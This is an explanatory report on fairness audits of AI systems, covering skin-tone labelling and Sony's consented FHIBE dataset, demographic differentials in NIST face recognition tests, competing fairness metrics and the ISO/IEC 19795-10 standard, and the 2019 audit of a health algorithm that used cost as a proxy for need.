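Researchers revised the skin scale too. In 2022 Google adopted the ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk designed to describe darker skin in more detail, and Meta used it to label the FACET dataset. In 2023 William Thong and colleagues at Sony proposed that auditors also record whether skin is redder or yellower, since a light-to-dark scale misses that difference. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats skin tone as a continuous quantity, so auditors need not decide in advance where "lighter" ends. No rule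 requires developers to use any of these methods, and Fitzpatrick's six types remain in use.

The most careful attempt at a dataset with consent is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. The subjects reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin type, and their median pay was twelve times the applicable minimum wage. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money. Of the 27 earlier datasets the Sony team reviewed, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

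FHIBE's detailed labels help to explain gaps as well as measure them. Three face verification models were less accurate for people who use "she", and the Sony team traced this to their more varied hairstyles. Knowing this, a developer can make the model work better across hairstyles instead of collecting more pictures of women. The labels also helped to explain why two datasets gave opposite results. Software that detects people worked better for darker skin on FHIBE but for lighter skin on FACET. For one detector, the difference on FHIBE disappeared among pictures in which most of the body was visible, so it probably had more to do with pose and obstruction than with skin colour. An auditor with only one of these datasets could have confidently reached a misleading conclusion.

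Collecting images with consent was expensive. Sony bought 28,703 images for nearly $308,500 and rejected almost two thirds of them, many because of faulty consent or copyright forms. Fixed costs added about $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published image, not counting the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Paying well may also have attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because the sender seemed not to be the person shown. It then searched for a random 400 of the remaining subjects, found 14 of them online and removed those too. The dataset is still small for an audit that divides it by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin type together, because half of the resulting 1,234 groups have nine images or fewer.

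Sony is the clearest user of FHIBE so far. In the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026), Alice Xiang of Sony says that several business units tried FHIBE before its release and that it is in use across the company. The terms on Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* page allow training on it only to build tools that reduce bias, so it cannot replace the scraped photographs used to train most models. When AI Magazine (2026) asked Xiang why more AI companies had not followed, the first barrier she named was the resources required. Researchers also still use older datasets. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), for instance, tests its method on FACET and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

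### Companies that withdrew the product

IBM removed face recognition features from its public API in September 2019 and left the face recognition market in June 2020. That same month, Amazon paused police use of its face recognition product for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law on it. The June 2020 decisions came during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, after years of campaigning by civil rights groups that had cited the audits. The audits probably contributed, but there's no way to say how much.

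Microsoft's later decision bears more directly on what *Gender Shades* tested. The company announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023, even though the classifier was almost perfect on the benchmark by 2018. According to the Algorithmic Justice League, Microsoft chose not to support a general system that purports to infer "emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair, and makeup".

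The main argument for withdrawal is that some tasks cause harm even when error rates are equal. A product that can answer only "male" or "female" must be wrong about every non-binary person. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites tests of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft in which all four products performed consistently worse on transgender people. A balanced set of parliamentarians' photos would not reveal these errors, and reducing the measured gap could make the product look fit for uses it should never have had.

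When a company removes a feature from public sale, outside auditors lose access to it, while business customers may go on using it. Raji and colleagues raise this worry about IBM's 2019 decision and about Kairos, which moved its service behind an expensive paywall after the second audit.

Not every company withdrew gender classification. Amazon still offered it when *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested it on faces grouped by attractiveness. Its precision was 100% for women rated attractive and 88.96% for women rated unattractive. No benchmark based on skin type would detect this difference.

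Twitter tested its own image cropping tool. The tool predicted which part of a picture people would look at and cropped the preview around it. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's researchers then placed pairs of faces in one image and recorded which face the tool kept. In May 2021, they reported an 8% departure from demographic parity in favour of women over men, and a 4% departure in favour of white people over Black people.

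These gaps were modest next to those in *Gender Shades*. Instead of trying to retrain the model, Twitter decided that people should choose how their own pictures appear, and began showing standard photographs uncropped on phones. In August 2021 it released the model's code and ran a "bias bounty", a contest that paid outsiders for finding harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the model favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants showed that it tended to crop out older and disabled people, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's own test had covered only race and gender. The contest came too late to influence the decision about cropping, and Twitter dismissed most of the team behind it in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

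### What auditors test now

Nobody appears to have repeated the original audit in 2025 or 2026. Doing so would be hard because IBM and Microsoft have dropped the feature and the photographs are no longer available. Researchers have turned to newer systems. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) presents its audit of Google and OpenAI image generators as a continuation of this work. It measures the gender and skin tone of the people in the generated images.

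General models that take both pictures and text can do what the retired classifiers did, even though no one sells them for that purpose. Xiang and colleagues tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to descriptions, on FHIBE pictures and found that it often got people's gender wrong when their hair did not fit the stereotype. In *FairLens*, Khazaie (2026) asked image-and-text models questions about hiring, law and health that no photograph of a face can answer, so the right response was to decline. The weakest model answered 99% of them, inferring things like qualifications, illness or threat from the face. A metric that only compares groups would pass a model that made such guesses about everyone equally, so Khazaie also scores whether the model declines.

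## From government face recognition tests to an international standard, 2019 to 2026

Critics widely cited *Gender Shades* against face recognition, although it had tested only gender classifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms that developers send it, examined whether their error rates also differed between demographic groups. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reported such differences in most of the algorithms. These findings prompted researchers to propose competing fairness metrics, and an international standard followed in 2024.

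A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the system reports a match. It can make two kinds of mistake:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system reports as a match.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that the system fails to match.

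FMR and FNMR are the false positive and false negative rates used in the earlier cases, calculated over pairs of photographs. A system with the same FMR and FNMR for every group therefore satisfies equalized odds. The correct answers are also easier to establish than in the COMPAS dispute, because testers usually know who is in each photograph.

In verification, or one-to-one matching, the system compares a person with a single photograph, as when a traveller shows a passport. In identification, or one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a database.

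### What NIST found in 2019

Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshot collection recorded race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for race, and included only 24 countries where this is reasonable because there is little long-distance immigration.

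Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. Biometrics specialists call these differences demographic differentials. False match rates often varied by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. False non-match rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

False matches in the application portraits were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among those born in Eastern Europe. In US mugshots, the false match rate was highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged.

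The two errors have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. False matches occur when the algorithm rates two people's faces as similar, and good photography does not prevent them. Training data is one likely reason, since several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern.

Misses depend much more on the photograph. In the mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, Black and white people had the lowest miss rates. In the lower-quality border pictures, misses were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's current results page, lists two possible causes of such a gap, which are poor lighting that underexposes dark skin and staff failing to adjust the camera for very tall or short people.

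More balanced training data helps with false matches but doesn't seem to be enough. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues trained models on a dataset balanced across four ethnic groups and found that balance alone did not produce the fairest system. They argue that balancing mainly shifts a group's average similarity scores, while false matches come from the few pairs of strangers with exceptionally high scores. They got better results by training the model to separate the most similar-looking strangers within each group. The dataset may also be less balanced than it looks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 policy report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, later analysis showed that the dataset's Asian and Indian faces consistently appear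 larger in the frame than the others.

NIST's study had limits as an audit of deployed systems. The photographs came from government systems in daily use, but the algorithms were prototypes and not necessarily the versions on sale. The researchers also didn't follow what happened to people the systems had misidentified. However, some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, so the technology does not inevitably produce a large gap.

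### Three ways to summarise the gaps

A buyer who compares algorithms has to look at two error rates for each of eight or more groups, so a single summary number is attractive. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed three such numbers. In each, the user picks a weight α, between 0 and 1, that sets how much false matches count relative to misses.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which scientists at the Swiss research institute Idiap proposed in November 2020, uses differences:

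FDR = 1 − [α × (max FMR − min FMR) + (1 − α) × (max FNMR − min FNMR)]

Here "max" and "min" refer to the groups with the highest and lowest rates. A score of 1 means perfect equality.

The Inequity Rate (IR), from NIST scientists in March 2021, uses ratios:

IR = (max FMR ÷ min FMR)^α × (max FNMR ÷ min FNMR)^(1 − α)

Perfect equality again gives 1, but inequality raises the score, with no upper limit.

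The third metric comes from Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They called it the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability, or GARBE. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists have long used to measure income inequality, and puts error rates in the place of incomes. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and a mean rate of x̄, the coefficient is:

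G = [n ÷ (n − 1)] × [Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)]

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

The coefficient is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. With two groups, it simplifies to the difference between their error rates divided by their sum.

Suppose an algorithm has these error rates for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio | Gini coefficient |
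|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 | 50 | 0.961 |
| FNMR | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 1.2 | 0.091 |

With both errors weighted equally (α = 0.5), the three metrics give:

- FDR = 1 − (0.5 × 0.00049 + 0.5 × 0.002) = 0.999
- IR = √50 × √1.2 = 7.7
- GARBE = 0.5 × 0.961 + 0.5 × 0.091 = 0.53

The first result looks nearly perfect, the second looks very unequal, and the third falls about halfway along its scale. For all three metrics, the ideal is equal error rates in every group, and they differ only in how they measure the distance from it. ProPublica and Northpointe, by contrast, disagreed about which kind of equality matters.

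The FDR uses the difference between the groups' false match rates. Both rates are tiny, so the difference is tiny too, even though one rate is 50 times the other. Giving false matches more weight makes the result more misleading. At α = 0.99 the FDR rises to 0.9995, so the algorithm looks fairer because nearly all the weight is on the error where the groups differ most. The IR and GARBE compare the rates relative to each other, so their absolute size doesn't matter. GARBE shows the disparity less dramatically than the IR because the Gini coefficient can't exceed 1, however large the ratio.

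Whether a difference or a ratio is the better guide depends on how people use the system. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates the case for differences with an extreme example. If a system errs once in a billion queries for one group and twice in a billion for another, the doubling may not matter. The gap in the table might also be harmless on a phone that compares its owner's face with one stored picture.

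In a database search the same gap can be serious, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Implications for 1:N* gives the probability that a search of N photographs returns at least one:

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With 1,000 photographs, group A's probability is 1% and group B's is 39%. These figures assume that everyone in the database belongs to the same group as the person in the search photograph, and that the algorithm runs a search as a series of separate comparisons, as most do. The federation adds that ratios also matter because a high ratio on good photographs may carry over to poor ones, such as surveillance stills, where errors of every kind are far more common.

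### Testing the metrics on 126 algorithms

Until 2022 nobody had tried the FDR or the IR on a large number of real algorithms. Howard and colleagues, who worked for the US Department of Homeland Security and its contractor, the Maryland Test Facility, realised that NIST had already published the data they needed. An annex to its 2019 study gave the error rates of 126 algorithms for eight groups, divided by race and sex, but only as charts in a PDF. The team copied the numbers by hand and released them as a spreadsheet.

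More than 95% of the algorithms had an FDR between 0.9 and 1, a tenth of the metric's scale. Almost all the variation came from misses. False matches didn't account for half of the typical result until their weight, α, reached 0.99. A buyer who worried about false accusations and set α to a seemingly high 0.8 would still have ranked algorithms mostly by their misses.

The IR separated the algorithms much better, with scores from 2.4 to 26.4 under equal weights. But a score of 12 is hard to interpret because the metric has no upper limit. The metric also fails when any group has no errors, because the formula then divides by zero. This becomes more likely as algorithms improve and as auditors divide people into smaller groups.

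From these problems the team drew three criteria for a usable metric:

1. Each type of error should contribute to the result in an intuitive way, given ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
2. The scale should have recognisable reference points, ideally a minimum and a maximum.
3. The metric should still work when a group has no errors.

The FDR fails the first criterion and the IR fails the other two. GARBE meets all three, which is unsurprising because the same people wrote the criteria and designed the metric. The criteria also concern only how convenient a number is to use, so meeting them is little evidence that a better score means less harm.

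Howard and colleagues acknowledged GARBE's weaknesses. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. Merging the first two groups changes the counts to 10 and 10 and lowers the coefficient to 0. A developer could therefore improve a score just by choosing convenient groups, so the team asked testers to always report the groups they used and their sizes.

A fairness metric of this kind has to be read alongside accuracy, because a system that never reports a match treats everyone equally but is useless. The team therefore plotted GARBE against the overall miss rate and discarded every algorithm that another one beat on both, which left 9 of the 126. One of them missed 0.22% of true matches and had a GARBE of 0.54, while another missed 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37. A buyer choosing between those two has to judge whether the lower miss rate or the lower GARBE matters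 more.

### What the international standard requires

NIST considered the same question in IR 8429, a July 2022 draft report on how to summarise demographic differentials. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST's leading candidate was another ratio, the highest group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For the two groups in the example, this ratio is 7.1 for false matches and 1.1 for misses. Among the algorithms NIST had tested, it was almost always between 1 and 2 for misses but ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 for false matches.

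NIST's public tables now also include the Gini coefficient. The false match table covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. For each algorithm, NIST lists the best and worst rates, the ratio between them, the worst rate relative to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. A separate table does the same for misses. NIST does not combine the false match and miss results as GARBE does, because it considers their relative importance "highly application dependent".

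The committee drafting an international standard came to a similar view. *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* (Vemury and Howard, 2022) describes the project from its start in August 2020 to November 2022. The first four working drafts drew 47, 68, 101 and 93 comments. By November 2022, the draft contained differences, ratios, the geometric mean measure and the Gini coefficient, but one slide reads "Aggregate measures now deprecated". Aggregate measures, such as GARBE, merge several gaps into an overall score.

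ISO (2024) published the standard in October as ISO/IEC 19795-10. Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement* reports that the final vote was unanimous and that Joy Buolamwini praised the result. The standard's two editors, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, had both helped to invent GARBE, so one might expect the standard to favour it. The text does not:

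| What the tester compares | Measures in the standard |
|---|---|
| One error rate, two groups | difference; ratio |
| One error rate, more than two groups | highest rate ÷ geometric mean; Gini coefficient |
| Several gaps combined into one score | aggregate measures, in an annex for information only |

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, write that the standard prescribes no single fairness metric. Linghu and colleagues (2026) use the Gini coefficient and present it as the way to follow the standard. The standard's text supports the first reading, because it permits the Gini coefficient but also other measures, such as the geometric mean measure.

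The standard also sets no pass mark, so regulators and buyers decide how large a gap they will accept. They can express this limit using at least one of the standard's methods. The firm requirements cover how to run and report a test. Before starting, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the error measures, the size of gap that would matter and the number of people needed. The tester must also record any differences between the test and the conditions in which the system will operate.

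Some of the standard's most detailed rules concern labels. Testers should not infer people's groups from the photographs under test, because a distorted lens, for example, could affect both the label and the match score. If they record sex, they must establish it by DNA analysis or by asking the person. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of gender classifiers helped start the process that led to the standard, but they judged skin type from photographs and gender partly from appearance, which would conflict with these rules. The rules would not have applied to their audit, however, because the standard excludes software that estimates gender, age or emotion.

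ISO marked the standard for revision in January 2025, less than four months after publishing it.

### Studies from 2026 in which the metrics disagree

The standard offers several measures, so a tester can conform to it and still influence which system looks fairest. Öztürk and colleagues demonstrated this with nine open models that accept both pictures and text. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that two faces belonged to the same person. They dropped one model because it produced only two different scores.

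The most accurate of the rest was FaceLLM-8B, a model trained specifically on faces. With the threshold set so that false matches and misses were equally common, its error rate was 5.1%. Qwen2-VL-2B, a general model, had an error rate of 33.7%, not far from guessing. The two measures of ethnic bias, both based on false match rates, ranked these models in opposite order. FaceLLM-8B had the smallest difference between its best and worst groups, at 2 percentage points. But the far less accurate Qwen2-VL-2B was fairer by Gini coefficient, at 0.059 against 0.092, because a model that is wrong a third of the time for every group has little room for large relative gaps.

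At stricter thresholds the ratio measures often gave no usable value, as Howard and colleagues had warned, because some groups had no false matches. Even the Gini coefficient is not always comparable between papers, because Linghu and colleagues include the correction n ÷ (n − 1) and Öztürk and colleagues leave it out. For the two groups in the worked example, the Gini coefficient for false matches would be 0.96 with the correction and 0.48 without it.

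Fime, a commercial testing company, reached a similar conclusion in research with academic partners. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* warns that different metrics can lead to different conclusions. Fime sells such tests, so it has some financial interest in their being complicated, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion.

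*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) is much weaker evidence for the same claim. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographic. The paper gives detailed figures for only one threshold, where the four groups rank in the same order, from best treated to worst, on accuracy, false positives and false negatives.

### Who uses the standard

The clearest adopter is the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies products for checking identity remotely. According to its *Bias in Biometrics*, the alliance's programme tests whether products reject legitimate users of some skin tones, ages or genders more often than others, and refers to the standard's options for measuring these differences.

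The programme counts only false rejections when it assesses bias, although NIST found much larger gaps in false matches. This choice is defensible because a false rejection may lock a legitimate customer out of a service, while a false match lets an impostor in and is mainly the operator's security problem. But if false matches are more common within one group, that group's members are also easier to impersonate, and a product could pass the bias test without anyone checking for this.

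Researchers have been slow to change their habits. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that most academic studies compared miss rates at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold. This hides differences between groups in false match rates, since almost every real system applies one threshold to everybody. Seven years later, Linghu and colleagues found that most papers still set a separate threshold for each group. Linghu's team also reported such figures, to allow comparison with earlier work, but they "strongly discourage" others from continuing the practice.

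Developers use NIST's tables in advertising. In 2022 the French company Idemia announced that it had the fairest of the 100 most accurate algorithms, as Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) again claimed a place in the "Top Tier in Fairness", this time for false positives in database searches. This publicity gives companies a reason to reduce the gaps, but they can choose what to publicise. In 2022 Corsight announced that its false match rates were equal between Black and white test groups, for both men and women. In the NIST results that Biometric Update quotes, the false match rate for Corsight's worst group was nearly 21 times the geometric mean.

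### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but the relative gaps in false matches have not clearly narrowed. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best verification algorithm's miss rate fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025, to 0.13%.

Part of the contrast comes from how NIST runs its tests. Within each demographic table, it sets every algorithm's threshold to produce the same overall false match rate (0.00003 in the table of false matches, 0.00001 in the table of misses), so a better algorithm has fewer misses. With a better algorithm, an operator could instead set a stricter threshold, which would reduce false matches for every group even if the ratio between groups stayed the same.

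In the March 2025 results, the top algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, or about one in 50 compared with about one in 15,000. This ratio is not comparable to the factor of 100 from 2019, because it compares the extremes of 50 narrow groups. Dividing one small group's noisy estimate by another's also amplifies the noise. Mislabelled photographs can also produce apparent false matches, and they may be more common in some countries' records.

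Averages over broader groups are steadier. Among the ten best algorithms, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. That may be true for his own customers, but outsiders can't check the figure because the federation cites only a personal communication.

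More recent results suggest that the gaps persist. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation from June, includes the results of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, all at one threshold:

| Both men born in | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Kenya | about 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | about 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | about 1 in 1,600 |
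| Ghana | about 1 in 1,550 |

The September 2026 results showed changes among the leading algorithms, but demographic disparities "remain persistent", according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

The best evidence on the trend comes from developers that sent NIST several versions of their algorithms between 2018 and 2026, because the test conditions stayed the same. The Federation of American Scientists found that the gap had shrunk greatly for some of these developers but not for others, and had grown in some cases. Publishing the results therefore did not lead the whole industry to improve as the companies named in *Gender Shades* did. False matches may be harder to fix than gender labels. Pressure on developers may also have been weaker, since NIST's tables cover hundreds of algorithms and dozens of columns, and almost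 any company can find a result that makes it look good.

It is also unclear how much a smaller gap would help the people whom face recognition has harmed most. By March 2026 the federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States after a face recognition error, mostly of Black people. One of them was Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after police searched with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Investigators often run such searches with no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. Grother and colleagues point out that gaps in the algorithm's false positive rate do not matter in these searches, because every search for someone not in the database produces false candidates. The outcome depends on which candidate the investigator picks and whether the police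 look for other evidence before making an arrest.

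## Health care audits that changed what models predict and how datasets are described, 2019 to 2026

Face recognition testers can usually check a system's output against the right answer, but medical records contain no direct measure of a patient's health needs. A model meant to find the patients with the greatest needs therefore has to predict something else that the records do contain. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an audit of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The audit found that the algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted what patients would cost. Unlike Northpointe, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data and began working with the auditors on a fix.

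### The comparison of patients with equal scores

The algorithm selected patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the algorithm. The hospital had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Because the hospital was a customer of the manufacturer, the team had much better access than outside auditors normally get, and could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what happened to the patients afterwards. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis.

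This hospital automatically marked patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. For other patients in the top 45%, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, these patients should have been equally ill on average. With R for the score and H for a measure of ill health, the condition is:

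E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

This is a form of calibration, one of the three conditions in the 2016 impossibility proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Mullainathan worked on both studies. The algorithm failed the test. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

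The algorithm passed the same test when the researchers compared patients' costs instead of their illness. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit that checked only the algorithm's stated job would have found almost nothing wrong.

### How an accurate model can disadvantage a group

The two results are compatible because Black patients at the hospital cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest other obstacles, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

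A simplified example shows how the gap in spending becomes a gap in care:

1. Suppose that each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in a white patient. Black patients get less treatment, so each condition costs $1,600.
2. A model learns to predict these costs perfectly. It doesn't need to know anyone's race, because last year's bills and appointments already reflect the difference.
3. The hospital offers extra care to everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more.
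4. A white patient qualifies with four conditions. A Black patient with four conditions has a predicted cost of $6,400 and needs a fifth to qualify.

The model in the example predicts every patient's cost correctly. If the auditor treats cost as the true outcome, the false positive and false negative rates are zero for both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. Yet at a score of $8,000, Black patients have 25% more conditions than white patients, close to the real figure. Making a model like this more accurate would only reproduce the spending gap more closely. The real algorithm also left out race.

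Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sick people have higher medical bills, insurers record those bills carefully, and care management is partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But the researchers point out that care management programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration and do not reduce costs overall. Even a hospital that cared only about money might therefore do better to predict avoidable emergencies.

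### What a different target achieved

The audit's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm can know in advance, so 46.5% is not a realistic forecast of what a better model would do.

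The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in what they predicted, and none used race. For the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, the results were:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
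| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it ranked highest. The new group accounted for less spending but more illness, so whether the change improved the model depends on the programme's purpose.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had depended only on the score and chance. If doctors had picked the patients predicted to have the most conditions among those with similar scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

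When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried training the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That figure shows that the repair worked on stored records. It does not come from a trial with patients, so it does not count anyone who received a nurse or an appointment because of the repair. When the paper appeared, the company and the researchers were still developing the change and hoped to include it in a future version of the product.

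### From one audit to a general method

In June 2021 some of the same researchers turned the audit into instructions for other organisations. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, set out four steps:

1. List every algorithm that the organisation uses, and make a senior person responsible for the list.
2. For each one, write down the "ideal target" that it should predict and the "actual target" that it does predict. Then check whether people with the same score have the same level of the ideal target, whatever their group.
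3. Retrain a biased algorithm on a better target, or stop using it.
4. Set up regular audits, documentation and a way for staff to report concerns.

The second step is the main addition to ordinary bias testing. Many audits check whether a model works less well for groups underrepresented in its training data. The *Playbook* reports, from experience in health care, that a badly chosen target is a far more common cause of bias. For example, a clinic may want software to predict which patients will choose not to come to their appointments, but its records of missed appointments also include people who couldn't get there.

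The right metric also depends on the decision. Places in a care management programme are scarce, so giving one to a healthier patient takes it from a sicker one, and a score needs to mean the same thing for every patient. In an emergency department, missing a heart attack does far more harm than an unnecessary initial assessment, so the *Playbook* gives priority to false negatives. The *Playbook* reports that, at one large medical centre, a standard triage scale was much better at catching critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients. The scale relies partly on how many resources a nurse expects the patient to use, which raises the same problem as relying on cost.

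A better target may still be biased. Patients get a diagnosis only if they see a doctor, so a count of chronic conditions can miss people with poor access to care. The *Playbook* recommends checking several measures, including laboratory results, although those exist only for people who had the test. One of its partners planned to send home-testing kits to people who had a high predicted risk of uncontrolled diabetes but had not been tested by a doctor.

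The document lists several insurers and a hospital emergency department as collaborators, so organisations did try the method. It is weaker evidence of the method's results, because its main before-and-after figure, a rise in the Black share of the priority group from 14% to 27%, comes from the 2019 experiment.

The *Playbook* also warns that no basic check can reveal a wrong target, because someone first has to say what the right one would be. Later researchers automated part of the work, though a person still had to propose the targets to compare. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a measure that its developers tested on the three targets in the table above. They report that it could identify the least biased of the three from a sample of only 1,024 patients.

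### Recommendations on health datasets

STANDING Together (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability), an international project that began in December 2021, took up a related problem, that developers often know too little about the data they use. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the project's 29 recommendations and cites the 2019 audit as its first example of algorithmic bias. It also cites chest X-ray software that missed disease more often in underserved groups and a kidney injury model that worked less well for women, so the audit was one influence among several.

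The project used the Delphi method, in which a panel votes on proposals over several rounds, with the wording revised between rounds. The organisers drafted 30 items from a review of existing standards and a survey. In the first online round, 194 people from 25 countries voted, but only 106 voted in the second and 71 in the third, which concerned a single late proposal. Between rounds, the organisers consulted the public, interviewed 28 dataset experts and tried the draft on datasets about COVID-19, heart failure and breast screening. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, voted on the final 32 items and dropped three.

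The online votes removed an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. The meeting was stricter and required 70% to vote in favour. The final list therefore has the support of a small, carefully chosen group, after comments from a much larger one. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 of the recommendations concern how to document a dataset. Under these, its makers should disclose whom the data cover and what their limitations are. Common problems include missing groups, groups merged into a category such as "other", and records that are less complete for some people than for others. If a dataset lacks this information, Alderman and colleagues want users to treat the absence as a limitation in itself.

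The remaining 11 recommendations are for people who use datasets to build or test medical AI. These users should record their choices about data and models, and test how those choices affect performance in different groups, especially groups that already have worse health. The project describes its recommendations as prompts for investigation and discourages using them as a checklist.

Good documentation would probably not have prevented the bias that Obermeyer's team found. The claims data recorded costs accurately. Even with a full description of the patients, someone would still have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and that is more the job of the dataset's user than of its maker.

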